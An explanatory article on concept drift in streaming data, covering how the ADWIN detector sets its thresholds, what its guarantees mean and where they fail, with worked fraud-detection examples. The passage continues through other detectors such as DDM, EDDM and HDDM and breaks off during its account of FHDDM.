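# Concept drift in data streams: how ADWIN and other detectors work, how learners recover, and how reliable the predictions are

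## What is concept drift, and how can a learner respond to it?

Concept drift is a change over time in the process that generates the data a predictive model works on. For example, a model trained to flag fraudulent card payments relies on the fraud patterns in its training data. When criminals switch to a new method, those patterns stop matching new payments, and accuracy falls even though the model hasn't changed. Drift also affects spam filters, demand forecasts and models that monitor industrial sensors. Researchers have worked on the problem since the 1980s. Many of their remedies combine a detector, which is a statistical procedure that signals when the data seem to have changed, with a learner that can discard what it learned from older data. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà published in 2007, is one of the standard detectors.

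A data stream is a sequence of examples that arrive one after another, with no known end, and that a system can store only in part. Each example consists of inputs X, such as a payment's amount, time and merchant, and a label Y, here "fraud" or "genuine". Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, complain that academic researchers often treat storing any examples as taboo. They argue that a stream is only a way of accessing data, so a system can still keep a buffer of recent examples.

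### One payment, from arrival to update

Suppose a payment arrives and the current model predicts that it is genuine. Later the true label comes in, perhaps because the cardholder has complained. The system records a 0 if the prediction was right or a 1 if it was wrong. The learning algorithm trains on the payment only after this check, and the updated model handles the next one. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, call these steps predict, diagnose and update.

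Test-then-train evaluation, also called prequential evaluation, scores each prediction before the model learns from that example's label. This uses every example for both testing and training without testing the model on examples it has already seen. Cross-validation, the usual method for fixed datasets, is a poor fit for drifting streams because it mixes up the order of the data. It would let a model train on next month's fraud cases before being tested on this month's.

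After a million examples, one more barely moves a running average of the errors, so evaluators often average over a recent window instead. Gama and colleagues point out that a classifier that does very well on the first half of a stream and very badly on the second can get the same overall score as one that is mediocre throughout.

Most experiments also assume that labels arrive immediately, but in card fraud they are delayed. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (Lucas and Jurgovsky, 2020) puts the average delay at a week, while *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a range of 30 to 180 days.

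### Real and virtual drift

The joint distribution P(X, Y) describes how often each combination of inputs and label turns up. Concept drift occurs between times t and u when P_t(X, Y) ≠ P_u(X, Y). The joint distribution factors into two parts:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X) is the distribution of inputs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the inputs. Real drift is a change in P(Y|X). Virtual drift, also called covariate shift, is a change in P(X) alone. Lucas and Jurgovsky give an example from card payments. The drift is virtual if customers' buying habits change with the seasons while fraudsters carry on as before, and real if fraudsters change their strategy.

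In an invented example, 80 percent of payments happen in shops and 20 percent online, and fraud accounts for one shop payment in 1,000 and one online payment in 100. Overall, 0.28 percent of payments are fraudulent. In December the online share rises to 50 percent, and the overall fraud rate nearly doubles, to 0.55 percent. The risk of each type of payment is the same as in November, so a model that estimated those risks correctly is still correct. Suppose instead that the online share stays at 20 percent, but criminals learn to clone cards for use in shops, and one shop payment in 100 becomes fraudulent. This is real drift, because the risk of a shop payment has changed, and a model that treats shop payments as almost safe is now wrong.

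Virtual drift can still raise the error rate. If the model errs on 1 percent of shop payments and 5 percent of online ones, the December shift alone raises its error rate from 1.8 to 3 percent. Anyone monitoring only the errors might discard the model, even though the relationship between inputs and labels has not changed.

Whether retraining helps depends on where the inputs have moved. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes "zoom-in" virtual drift, where the stream concentrates on part of the familiar input space, from "expansionary" drift, where it enters regions that earlier data never covered. The old model has learned nothing about those new regions, so new training data are valuable even though no existing relationship has changed. This explains the rule of thumb in *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) that real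 drift typically calls for retraining or a reset, while covariate shift only sometimes does.

Shifts in the inputs are easy to find in real payment data. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) covers Belgian card transactions from March to May 2015. For each pair of days, the researchers trained a classifier to tell which day a transaction came from. The more accurate the classifier, the more the two days differed. Lucas and Jurgovsky report that the days fell into groups that followed the calendar, with ordinary weekdays in one group and Sundays and public holidays in another.

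Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Gama and colleagues list several incompatible meanings that earlier papers gave to "virtual drift". Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, define the terms as above, but their card-fraud example reverses them, treating holiday spending as real drift and new fraud tactics as virtual drift.

### How a change unfolds

Drifts also differ in timing. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes each drift by its start point, its end point, and the distance between them, called its width. Abrupt drift has a width of zero. For example, when an engineer replaces a sensor with one that is calibrated differently, the data follow a new distribution from the next reading on.

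In gradual drift, the old and new concepts coexist for a while. Each example comes from one or the other, and the new one becomes more and more likely. If f_t is the probability that the example at time t comes from the new concept, then

P_t = (1 − f_t) · P_old + f_t · P_new

with f_t rising from 0 to 1. Gama and colleagues give the case of a news reader whose interest moves from houses to holiday homes, but who keeps going back to houses for a time. Incremental drift passes through intermediate concepts instead, as when a sensor slowly wears out and each week's readings are a little further off than the last.

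Gradual and incremental drift are not clearly separated. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) tried to distinguish them with formal definitions in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, and concluded that a drift can be a mixture of two concepts, a steady progression from one to the other, or both. Their example of steady progression is the introduction of chips in credit cards. New types of fraud spread as more customers received the new cards, and the drift stopped once everybody had one.

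In recurring drift, an earlier concept returns. For example, public transportation use alternates between a workday pattern and a weekend pattern. Read and Žliobaitė would not count this as drift, because they reserve the word for changes nobody can foresee. They treat hotter summers and cooler winters as part of the concept. The distinction matters in practice because a model that has the day of the week as an input can learn the alternation as an ordinary pattern, and the apparent drift disappears.

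Webb and colleagues draw two further distinctions that affect how a learner should react. First, a change may affect only part of the input space. A new form of fraud changes the risk of the payments it touches but leaves older forms of fraud as they were, so most of the model remains sound. Second, some changes are brief. An online store's Cyber Monday sales are very different from those during the rest of the year, and a learner that rebuilds its model around them will predict poorly when sales return to normal the next day.

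### How much of the past to keep

A learner can't observe P(X, Y) directly. It receives individual examples, and *The Window Dilemma* (2026) notes that each one could in principle be drawn from a different distribution. To estimate anything, the learner has to pool examples from some period and treat them as if they came from the same concept. The simplest way is to keep a sliding window of the n most recent examples, dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives.

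The window size n is hard to choose because short windows give noisy estimates and long ones are slow to show a change. If a model's true error rate is 10 percent, the rate measured over 100 examples has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so readings of 7 or 13 percent are routine. Over 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is 0.3 points. Suppose the true rate then jumps to 30 percent. After 100 more examples, the short window contains only new data, and its average is near 30 percent. The long window still holds 9,900 old examples, so its expected average is 10.2 percent, which is hard to distinguish from no change.

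The same trade-off applies to the data a model trains on. A short training window lets the learner follow changes quickly but gives it few examples in stable periods. A long window gives better estimates while the concept holds but keeps outdated examples after it changes. Some methods instead give old examples ever smaller weights, but someone must then choose how fast the weights shrink, which involves the same trade-off.

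No fixed window length suits a stream whose rate of change is unknown and varies. A learner can instead use a variable-length window, which grows while the data look alike and shrinks when they don't. ADWIN is a method for deciding when to shrink it. Even a well-chosen window relies on recent data being the relevant data, which can be false when drift recurs. For example, last December may be a better guide to this December than November is.

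### Adapting with and without an alarm

Passive adaptation updates the model continuously or on a schedule, without testing for change. A bank that retrains its fraud model every night on the last 30 days of payments is adapting passively. Active adaptation uses a drift detector, a procedure that monitors a stream of numbers and raises an alarm when their distribution seems to have changed. The alarm triggers a repair, such as a reset, which discards the model's learned state and retrains it on recent data.

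Passive methods forget at a constant speed whether or not the stream is changing. Gama and colleagues see this as their main weakness, because it is too slow after an abrupt change and wastes useful data when the stream is stable. But passive methods don't depend on a detector being right, and their steady updating suits slow drift with no clear moment of change. An active learner can keep a long history while the stream is stable and drop it quickly when the stream changes, provided the detector's alarms are reliable.

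Read and Žliobaitė argue that keeping errors low doesn't strictly require knowing when drift occurred, and that detection on real data is unlikely to be accurate. But they add that inaccurate detection may still be useful, because alarms cause the system to replace models often enough to keep them up to date. If so, a detector's benefit could come largely from frequent replacement and only partly from good timing. To separate these effects, a test must compare a learner that uses a detector with one that retrains on a schedule, as well as with a model that never changes.

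Many detectors monitor the error stream, the sequence of 0s and 1s that test-then-train evaluation produces. This stream is convenient because it has only one number per example, however complicated the inputs, and is directly tied to the accuracy people care about. But it requires labels, and it can't reveal a change that doesn't affect the errors.

A detector can raise a false alarm, which is an alarm when no change has occurred, or miss a real change. If it detects the change, the detection delay is the number of examples between the change and the first alarm after it. Making a detector less prone to false alarms tends to make it slower to detect changes or more likely to miss them. For example, a crude rule might divide the error stream into blocks of 100 examples and raise an alarm whenever a block contains 16 or more errors. If the true error rate is a constant 10 percent, about one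 block in 25 will reach that threshold by chance, producing about 400 false alarms in a million examples. Raising the threshold to 20 errors reduces this to about 20 false alarms. But if the error rate then rises to 15 percent, the stricter rule takes more than 900 examples on average to raise an alarm, compared with around 230 for the looser one.

Better statistics can improve the trade-off between false alarms and missed changes, but can't eliminate it. How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the learner responds. If it resets, it loses a good model. When the detector misses a change, the learner keeps using a bad model.

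### Hoeffding trees and online bagging

Much of the research on drift uses decision trees as the learner. A decision tree passes an example through a series of tests ("is the amount above $500?") until it reaches a leaf, which holds a prediction. Classic algorithms choose each test by going over the whole dataset, which a stream doesn't allow. In *Mining High-Speed Data Streams*, Domingos and Hulten introduced the Hoeffding tree, which reads each example only once. Each leaf keeps counts of the input values and labels that reach it, and the algorithm uses these counts to score every candidate test by how well it would separate the labels. It splits the leaf when the best test outscores the second best by more than chance could plausibly explain. The required margin comes from the Hoeffding bound, a result in probability theory, and shrinks as examples accumulate. If the lead is a tenth of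 the score's possible range, Domingos and Hulten calculate that 380 examples limit the risk of choosing the wrong test to 0.1 percent, and 345 more reduce it to one in a million. The method assumes that the distribution stays the same. The basic algorithm never revisits a split, so after real drift the tree keeps sorting new examples by old tests. Read and Žliobaitė call this problem "catastrophic remembering".

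An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, called experts or base learners. Bagging, a standard way to build one, trains each expert on its own random sample of the dataset, drawn with replacement, so some examples appear several times in a sample and others not at all. The experts then make somewhat different mistakes, and a vote among them cancels some of these out. Oza and Russell (2001), in *Online Bagging and Boosting*, adapted bagging to data that arrive one example at a time. In a large dataset, the number of copies of a given example in a sample very nearly follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. Oza explains in a later paper, also titled *Online Bagging and Boosting*, that the sampling can therefore happen as each example arrives. For each expert, the algorithm draws a number k from that distribution and trains the expert on the example k times. The expert skips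 the example about 37 percent of the time, trains on it once another 37 percent of the time, and otherwise trains on it twice or more. Every expert has an equal vote. Online bagging by itself does nothing about drift, but when it is unclear whether the old concept has gone, an ensemble can hedge by keeping some experts as they are and restarting others on new data.

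## How does ADWIN decide that a stream has changed?

ADWIN reads a stream of numbers one at a time and keeps the most recent ones in a window. Usually each number is 0 for a correct prediction or 1 for an error, so the window's average estimates the model's current error rate. The window grows while its older and newer parts have similar averages. When the averages differ by more than chance could plausibly explain, ADWIN drops old values and raises an alarm. Bifet and Gavaldà designed the method in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (2007) so that users would not have to guess how fast their data would change.

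### The algorithm, one value at a time

When a new value arrives, ADWIN does the following:

1. It adds the value to the recent end of the window.
2. It splits the window in two at every possible point. Each split gives an older part W0 with n0 values and a newer part W1 with n1 values, and ADWIN calculates the average of each part.
3. It compares the difference between the two averages with the cut threshold for that split, ε_cut. If the difference reaches the threshold at any split, ADWIN drops old values and returns to step 2.
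4. Once every split is below its threshold, ADWIN reports the average of the remaining window, with an alarm if it has dropped anything.

The pseudocode in a 2006 preprint of the paper has the stopping inequality reversed. A program that followed it would discard data from a stable stream. Bifet's lecture slides *Concept Drift* (2012) correctly state that the loop stops when the difference is smaller than ε_cut at every split.

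ADWIN checks every split because it doesn't know in advance where any change happened. Bifet's slides use the window 101010110111111 as an illustration. If the window is split after the ninth value, the older side has five 1s in nine values and the newer side has six 1s in six, so the averages are 0.56 and 1. With so few values, the stricter of ADWIN's two thresholds is about 1.2 for this split at a typical setting. Averages of 0s and 1s can't differ by more than 1, so this split can't exceed that threshold. Even a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s can't trigger a cut until the window has at least 22 values.

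Published versions of ADWIN differ in how much of the window they drop. The simplest drops all of W0 at once. Bifet's version removes a piece from the old end, tests again, and stops as soon as the remaining window passes. Practical versions also compress the window and test only some of the splits to save time.

### Where the threshold comes from

The first threshold follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample is likely to be from its true value. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form for sums of independent, bounded values. For the average μ̂ of n independent values between 0 and 1, with true mean μ, it becomes

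P(|μ̂ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The chance that the average differs from the true mean by 0.1 or more is at most 27 percent with 100 values and at most 4 in a billion with 1,000.

ADWIN compares two averages, so it needs the corresponding bound for a difference. Frías-Blanco, del Campo-Ávila and colleagues, in *Online and Non-parametric Drift Detection Methods Based on Hoeffding's Bounds*, use a one-sided version. Applying it in both directions gives

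P(|(μ̂0 − μ̂1) − (μ0 − μ1)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²), where m = 1/(1/n0 + 1/n1)

m works as an effective sample size and depends mostly on the size of the smaller part. With 100 new values, m is about 91 if there are 1,000 old values, and still just under 100 if there are a million.

If nothing has changed, then μ0 = μ1 and any observed difference is noise. Let δ' be the false-alarm probability we are willing to accept for one split. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ' and solving for ε gives a threshold of √(ln(2/δ')/(2m)). ADWIN's published threshold has a 4 in place of the 2, which makes it slightly more cautious:

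ε_cut = √( (1/(2m)) · ln(4/δ') ), with δ' = δ/n

Here n is the length of the whole window and δ is the confidence parameter, which the user sets. ADWIN divides δ by n because it tests many splits, and each could raise a false alarm. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of them does is no more than the sum of their individual probabilities. A window of n values has n − 1 splits, each with a false-alarm probability of at most δ/n, so the total stays below δ. The union bound holds even though the comparisons overlap heavily.

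This correction raises the threshold slowly as the window grows, because n appears inside a logarithm. For the same m and δ = 0.002, the threshold for a window of a million values is about a fifth higher than for a window of 1,000.

In the formula, m is half the harmonic mean of the two lengths, though Khan and Sadaoui, like many others, call it the harmonic mean. A program that uses the harmonic mean in place of m will have thresholds about 30 percent too low, and the guarantee will no longer apply.

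### A threshold that uses the variance

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any values between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for the highest possible variance, 0.25, which occurs when half the values are 0 and half are 1. When a model has a 10 percent error rate, the variance of its error stream is only 0.09, so the Hoeffding threshold is higher than necessary.

Bernstein's inequality takes the variance σ² into account. Pears, Sakthithasan and Koh (2014), in *Detecting concept change in dynamic data streams*, show that it is guaranteed to be tighter than Hoeffding's when σ² ≤ 1/4 − ε/3. For a deviation of 0.1, this covers error rates up to about 32 percent. ADWIN's second threshold has the same general shape:

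ε_cut = √( (2/m) · σ²_W · ln(2/δ') ) + (2/(3m)) · ln(2/δ')

Here σ²_W is the observed variance of the whole window. If we replace it with 1/4, the first term becomes the Hoeffding formula with a 2 in the logarithm. The second term protects against errors in short windows, where a few values can by chance make the variance look much too small. It shrinks quickly as m grows.

People mostly run ADWIN with the variance-based threshold, usually with a further shortcut, which sets δ' = δ/ln n instead of δ/n. Menelaus, an open-source Python library for drift detection, does both, with the variance-based threshold and δ = 0.002 as defaults. According to a comment in its code, which cites Bifet's 2006 work, the shortcut is sufficient in practice. The usual motivation is that the compressed window has far fewer splits to test. But with the code's bucket sizes, a window of 1,000 values still has roughly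 30 testable splits, while ln 1,000 is only 6.9, so the union bound doesn't cover them all. Menelaus has an optional setting "for totally rigorous performance guarantees", but this also uses ln n.

The variance is also only an estimate. Pears and colleagues defend using the sample variance in their own detector, which has at least 200 values. They calculate a 90 percent confidence interval for the variance whose upper end is 1.39 times its lower end, but this assumes a bell-shaped distribution. For 0s and 1s with a 10 percent error rate, the ratio is nearly 2. Menelaus starts testing when the window has more than 10 values, with as few as five on each side, so the estimate can be much worse soon after a cut.

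### What δ limits

Bifet and Gavaldà's theorem has two parts, and both are about a single time step. As Bifet restates them in his slides, they amount to this:

1. False positives: when every value in the window W has the same true mean, ADWIN cuts the window at this step with a probability of no more than δ.
2. False negatives: when the true averages of W0 and W1 differ by more than 2ε_cut at any split, ADWIN drops at least the whole of W0, with probability 1 − δ.

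The union bound above proves the first part, at least for a window of fixed length. The second part follows from the same inequality. If the true averages differ by more than 2ε_cut, the observed averages can differ by less than ε_cut only if the noise exceeds ε_cut, which is unlikely because of how ε_cut is chosen. Strictly, the second part describes the version that drops all of W0 at once, since the version that removes it piece by piece can stop while some of W0 remains.

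δ limits the probability of a false alarm at each time step, not over the life of the detector. On a stable stream of a million predictions, a limit of 0.002 per step allows up to 2,000 false alarms on average. The Menelaus documentation can mislead users here, because it states that ADWIN "will incorrectly detect drift with at most probability delta" without mentioning the time step. It also states that ADWIN detects drift correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, but omits the condition that the change must exceed 2ε_cut.

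The real number should be far lower, because both Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound are pessimistic, but false alarms still occur. As both parts of the window get longer, the variance-based threshold falls towards about 4.25 standard deviations of the difference. A single comparison reaches that level by chance about once in 50,000 times, and a long stream involves many comparisons. Pears and colleagues criticise ADWIN for repeatedly returning to old split points, and they consider its false-positive rate a weakness when the data are noisy.

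### From 10 percent errors to 30

Suppose a model has made 1,000 predictions with an error rate of 10 percent, and the rate then jumps to 30 percent. Let δ = 0.002, and assume for now that the observed averages equal the true rates. If the window is split at the true point of change, the two averages always differ by 0.2. The change is easiest to detect at this split, because any other split mixes old and new values on one side. ADWIN raises an alarm when the threshold falls to 0.2.

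After 226 new examples, the window has 1,226 values and m is 184.3. The logarithm ln(4 × 1,226/0.002) is 14.71, so the Hoeffding threshold is √(14.71/(2 × 184.3)) = 0.1998. This is below 0.2, so ADWIN cuts the window. One example earlier, the threshold was just above 0.2.

With the variance-based threshold and Menelaus's logarithmic correction, ADWIN detects the change after 107 new examples. By then m is 96.7 and the error rate over the whole window is 11.9 percent, which gives a variance of 0.105. The logarithm is 8.86, and the threshold's two terms are 0.139 and 0.061, which again add up to just under 0.2.

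It would be natural to credit the variance for this improvement, but most of it comes from the weaker correction for multiple splits. These are the delays for all four combinations:

| Threshold | δ' = δ/n | δ' = δ/ln n |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 226 | 136 |
| Variance-based | 191 | 107 |

The delay would be a little longer in Menelaus because it tests for change only on every 32nd value. The first test after the 107th new example would come at the 120th.

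The detection delay varies because observed averages fluctuate. If 26 of the first 70 predictions after the change are wrong, where we would expect 21, the variance-based test already fires at that point. If only 38 of the first 150 are wrong, where we would expect 45, the difference between the averages before and after the true change is still below the test's threshold.

The theorem guarantees detection only after a much longer delay than these typical ones. Its second part requires a difference of twice the threshold, and the Hoeffding threshold does not fall to 0.1 until about 4,200 new examples have arrived. ADWIN will almost certainly have raised an alarm long before then.

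Changing δ has a fairly weak effect on the delay, since δ also appears inside a logarithm. Raising it 25-fold, to 0.05, reduces the Hoeffding delay from 226 examples to 167. To limit the risk of any false alarm in a million predictions to 5 percent, a user could divide 0.05 by a million and set δ = 0.00000005. The delay then rises to 468 examples, which many users might accept.

In practice, people tune δ by trial and error. *When to Retrain* (2026), a study of retraining policies, praises ADWIN for replacing an empirically tuned threshold with δ, which directly expresses the tolerance for false alarms, but it still chose δ by testing five values on streams with an abrupt drift. The best value was 0.002, which gave no false alarms before the drift, while 0.001 occasionally missed the drift. With the study's window of 500 values, halving δ raises the thresholds by only 2 to 4 percent, so the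 missed drifts must have been close to the limit of what ADWIN could detect at either setting.

How many old values stay in the window after an alarm depends on the version of ADWIN. If ADWIN drops W0 whole, all 1,000 old values go at once, and the new average is 30 percent. If it removes one value at a time, as Bifet describes, and uses the Hoeffding threshold, it drops only 18 at first. Removing them shortens W0, which raises the threshold slightly, so the window passes the test again. ADWIN drops more old values as new ones arrive, but about 225 remain after 1,000 new examples. The window's average is then 26 percent, although the true error rate has been 30 percent for some time. A learner retrained on this window would also learn from the remaining old examples.

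### Sudden jumps and slow slopes

For a sudden jump of size Δ after a long stable period, the Hoeffding test detects the change when m reaches ln(4n/δ)/(2Δ²). The delay is therefore roughly proportional to 1/Δ², so a jump half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

The length of the stable period also matters. If the error rate rises from 10 to 15 percent after 10,000 stable predictions, the variance-based test needs about 1,000 new examples to detect the change. After only 1,000 stable predictions, the test never detects it, provided the averages match the true rates. The old average is too uncertain for such a small difference, and more new data can't make up for that because m can't exceed 1,000. ADWIN can therefore miss a second change that comes soon after a cut.

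A slope is harder to handle, because there is no single point at which old data become wrong. Suppose the mean rises by α with every new value. The average of the last n values then lags behind the current mean by about αn/2, so a long window is out of date. A short window is noisy, with a typical error of about σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the values. The sum of the two errors is smallest at

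n = (σ/α)^(2/3)

ADWIN isn't given the slope α, but it starts cutting when the lag αn/2 exceeds a threshold roughly proportional to 1/√n. Solving for n gives the result in Bifet and Gavaldà's analysis, a window length proportional to α^(−2/3), which matches the ideal scaling. They call this length optimal because even someone who knew the slope could improve on it only by a constant factor. If the drift becomes eight times slower, the window becomes four times longer, without anyone adjusting a setting.

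The constant factor can be large, though. If an error rate starts at 10 percent and rises by one percentage point every 100 predictions, the formula gives an ideal window of about 208 predictions. When this rise follows 10,000 stable predictions, the variance-based test with δ = 0.002 first detects a change about 950 predictions after the rise begins, when the true error rate has almost doubled.

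### The original experiments

Bifet and Gavaldà first tried ADWIN on streams of random bits. They controlled the probability of a 1, so they could count false alarms and measure how far the window's average was from that probability.

They then combined ADWIN in two ways with Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that estimates how often each input value occurs with each label and multiplies these frequencies as if the inputs were unrelated. In the first, ADWIN runs outside the model, monitors its error rate and signals when it needs revision. Most later work on drift detection uses ADWIN like this. In the second, ADWIN runs inside the model and maintains the frequencies themselves, so each estimate has its own window. If the link between one type of merchant and fraud changes, only the windows for that link have to shrink, and the rest of the model keeps its long history. This requires many windows.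 A model with ten inputs, five possible values for each and two labels would need 100 of them.

Bifet and Gavaldà compared their methods with fixed-size and variable-size windows on synthetic and real streams, and reported good results. According to Pears and colleagues, ADWIN did better on almost every measure, including false alarms, missed changes and sensitivity to slow drift. The other methods were an earlier detector by Gama and colleagues and a fixed-size window that is emptied after a change. This was a reasonable comparison for 2007, but many more detectors are available today.

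### A gap in the proof, and a repair

The most thorough later analysis of ADWIN comes from research on bandit problems, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs, such as advertisements that users may or may not click. When the payoffs change over time, the program needs a measure of how accurate its current estimates are. Komiyama, Fouché and Honda turned to ADWIN for this measure in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) and found the original proof incomplete.

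The proof treats the window's length as fixed, but the length depends on ADWIN's earlier decisions. After a cut, the remaining values are in the window partly because they looked different from the ones before them, so they are no longer a random sample. The proof still holds for the first false alarm on a stable stream, because until then the window contains the whole stream and its length is known in advance.

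Komiyama and colleagues account for how ADWIN chooses its window by bounding the error of every window it could end up with. A stream of T values has at most T² of them. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, with probability at least 1 − 2/T, the average of every window W' is within √(ln(T³)/(2|W'|)) of its true value, where |W'| is the window's length. Because this bound covers all windows at once, it holds for the current window however ADWIN chose it.

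Their theorems use a slightly different threshold, which adds up separate error margins for the two parts, and set δ = 1/T³. This is so strict that, in a stream of a million values, the jump from 10 to 30 percent would go undetected for about 6,600 examples. Their experiments used values of δ between 0.1 and 0.0001, so the theorems don't directly cover those runs or Menelaus's defaults.

The theorems are still informative about ADWIN's behaviour because they bound the distance between the window's average and the true mean, summed over the stream, which is more useful than the number of correct alarms. On a stable stream, this total is at most about √(6T ln T), or 9,100 for a million values, which is less than 0.01 per value. The error per value shrinks towards zero as the stream goes on. A fixed-length window can't achieve this because the noise in its average never shrinks.

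With M abrupt changes, the total grows no faster than √(MT), apart from logarithmic factors. Komiyama and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that this bound doesn't depend on whether the changes are large enough to detect. The case above, in which ADWIN never detects a rise from 10 to 15 percent, helps to explain why. After 10,000 new predictions, the 1,000 old ones still in the window pull its average down to 14.5 percent, only half a point too low. Changes that ADWIN misses for a long time do little damage to its estimate. ADWIN is therefore more reliable for estimating an average than for establishing that a change took place.

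The original argument for gradual drift covered a mean that changes at a constant rate. Komiyama and colleagues allow the mean to move in any way, as long as it moves by no more than b per step. The window is still likely to grow to a length of order b^(−2/3), and the typical error is of order b^(1/3), so the drift has to be eight times slower for the error to halve.

### When the assumptions fail

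All of these results assume that the values are independent, or nearly so. Errors often come in runs, for example when a fraud ring makes dozens of similar payments in an hour and the model misjudges all of them. In the extreme case where every outcome occurs four times in a row, the window contains only a quarter as much information as its length suggests. When the Hoeffding test fired in the worked example, the bound on the probability of a false alarm at that one split would then rise from less than two in a million to about 10 percent.

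Komiyama and colleagues use the Azuma–Hoeffding version of the inequality, which relaxes this assumption. It lets the probability of an error depend on what came before, as it must when a model learns from every example. The bound then applies to the average of those changing probabilities. Runs can still cause problems, because the probability of an error really is higher during a run, and ADWIN may correctly detect a change that is over by the time anyone responds.

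A model's error rate normally falls as it trains. ADWIN tests the size of a difference but not its direction, so it also cuts the window when the model improves. This is right for estimating the current error rate, but a system that resets its model at every alarm would discard a model that had improved. Pears and colleagues' detector raises an alarm only if errors have increased, and a system that uses ADWIN can easily add the same check.

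The values must also lie in a known range, which is a problem for sensor readings or payment amounts but not for an error stream. For values that span a range R, the Hoeffding threshold has to be R times as large, and if the range is unknown, there is no guarantee. Menelaus checks that its input is a single column of numbers, but not that they lie between 0 and 1. In the variance-based formula, the first term grows with the units of measurement while the second stays the same, so ADWIN can reach different decisions about the same payments in dollars and in cents. Rescaling the values to between 0 and 1 beforehand avoids this.

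ADWIN detects only changes in the mean. If a stream switches from a constant 0.5 to alternating 0s and 1s, its average stays the same and ADWIN misses the change. Changes in a model's error rates can also cancel out. The model in the earlier example errs on 1 percent of shop payments and 5 percent of online ones, or 1.8 percent overall when 80 percent of payments are made in shops. If the rate for shop payments doubles to 2 percent while the rate for online payments drops to 1 percent, the overall rate is still 1.8 percent, although the model has become worse for most customers. Running ADWIN separately on each type of payment could reveal both changes.

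## How do other detectors work, and how well do detectors find known changes?

Most other detectors need less computation than ADWIN, which tests many splits of its window. Some keep a running score that rises when the model makes more errors than usual, and raise an alarm when the score gets too high. Others compare one recent sample with one older sample. Detectors with similar rules can behave very differently after a long stable period or on a new kind of data.

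### Detectors that accumulate evidence

The oldest of these methods is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which Page published in 1954. It adds up how far the values exceed their normal level and never lets the total fall below zero. Gama and colleagues give this rule:

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + x_t − v), with an alarm when g_t > λ

Here v is a tolerance for small changes and λ is the alarm threshold. The values x_t should average zero while nothing changes, so the user first subtracts the normal error rate from an error stream. Suppose that rate is 10 percent and v is 0.05. Each correct prediction then lowers the total by 0.15 and each error raises it by 0.85. At the normal rate the total tends to fall, so it stays near zero. If the error rate rises to 30 percent, the total climbs by 0.15 per prediction on average and reaches a threshold of 10 after about 67 predictions.

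The Page-Hinkley test is a variant that doesn't need to know the normal rate. It subtracts the running average x̄_t instead:

m_T = Σ (x_t − x̄_t − v), with an alarm when m_T exceeds its lowest value so far by more than λ

According to *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026), the expected detection delay after a jump of size Δ is about λ/(Δ − v). On an error stream, the threshold λ is roughly the number of excess errors needed for an alarm. λ is in the same units as the input, so a value that suits 0s and 1s can be far too low or too high for sales forecast errors.

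DDM (Drift Detection Method), which Gama and three co-authors published in 2004, treats the error rate like a measurement on a factory's quality-control chart. After i predictions, it calculates the error rate p_i since the start and its standard deviation σ_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i). It also stores the values p_min and σ_min from the moment when p_i + σ_i was lowest. It has two alarm levels:

- Warning: p_i + σ_i ≥ p_min + 2σ_min
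- Drift: p_i + σ_i ≥ p_min + 3σ_min

Because σ_i is on the left-hand side, the error rate has to rise by only about two standard deviations to reach the drift level. The rule is also unreliable at the start of a stream. DDM usually waits for about 30 predictions because its normal approximation is poor before then. A model with a true error rate of 10 percent has a 4 percent chance of making no errors in its first 30 predictions. If that happens, p_min and σ_min are zero, and the next error triggers an alarm.

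EDDM (Early Drift Detection Method) measures the distance between errors, counted in predictions. As Khan and Sadaoui describe it, EDDM adds the average distance to twice its standard deviation and divides the sum by the highest value that sum has reached. It issues a warning when this ratio falls below 0.95 and an alarm when it falls below 0.90. EDDM is meant to detect slow changes, and a lasting rise in the error rate from 10 to about 11 percent is enough to cross the alarm level. But the 0.90 limit doesn't depend on how much data there is. At a 10 percent error rate, the average distance still has a standard error of 9.5 percent after 100 errors, so it often falls by a tenth by chance, which makes frequent false alarms almost inevitable.

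The EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) detector tracks an error rate that gives older errors less weight. It raises an alarm when this rate exceeds the long-run error rate by more than a chosen number of standard deviations.

### Detectors that compare two samples

HDDM, by Frías-Blanco and colleagues, has two versions. HDDM-A (for "average") uses Hoeffding's inequality but tests only one split. It stores the point at which the average error rate plus its margin of error was lowest, and compares the errors before and after that point. With m as the effective sample size from the previous section, it raises an alarm when the newer average is higher by at least

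ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

HDDM-A's threshold is lower than ADWIN's Hoeffding threshold because it has no correction for testing many splits. Omitting the correction isn't entirely justified, since HDDM-A chooses its split after looking at the data and repeats the test at every step. HDDM-W gives recent errors more weight, so it can respond faster.

FHDDM (Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Method) uses a sliding window of fixed length n. *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods* (2017) explains that it compares the accuracy in the current window with the highest accuracy in any earlier window. It raises an alarm when the gap exceeds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For a window of 100 predictions and δ of one in a million, that is 26 percentage points. The formula treats the highest accuracy as the model's true accuracy, but the highest is usually too high because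 it comes from the window where chance helped most. A model that is right 90 percent of the time will typically have a window with only two or three errors at some point in 10,000 predictions. From then on, FHDDM compares the model's accuracy with 97 or 98 percent instead of 90.

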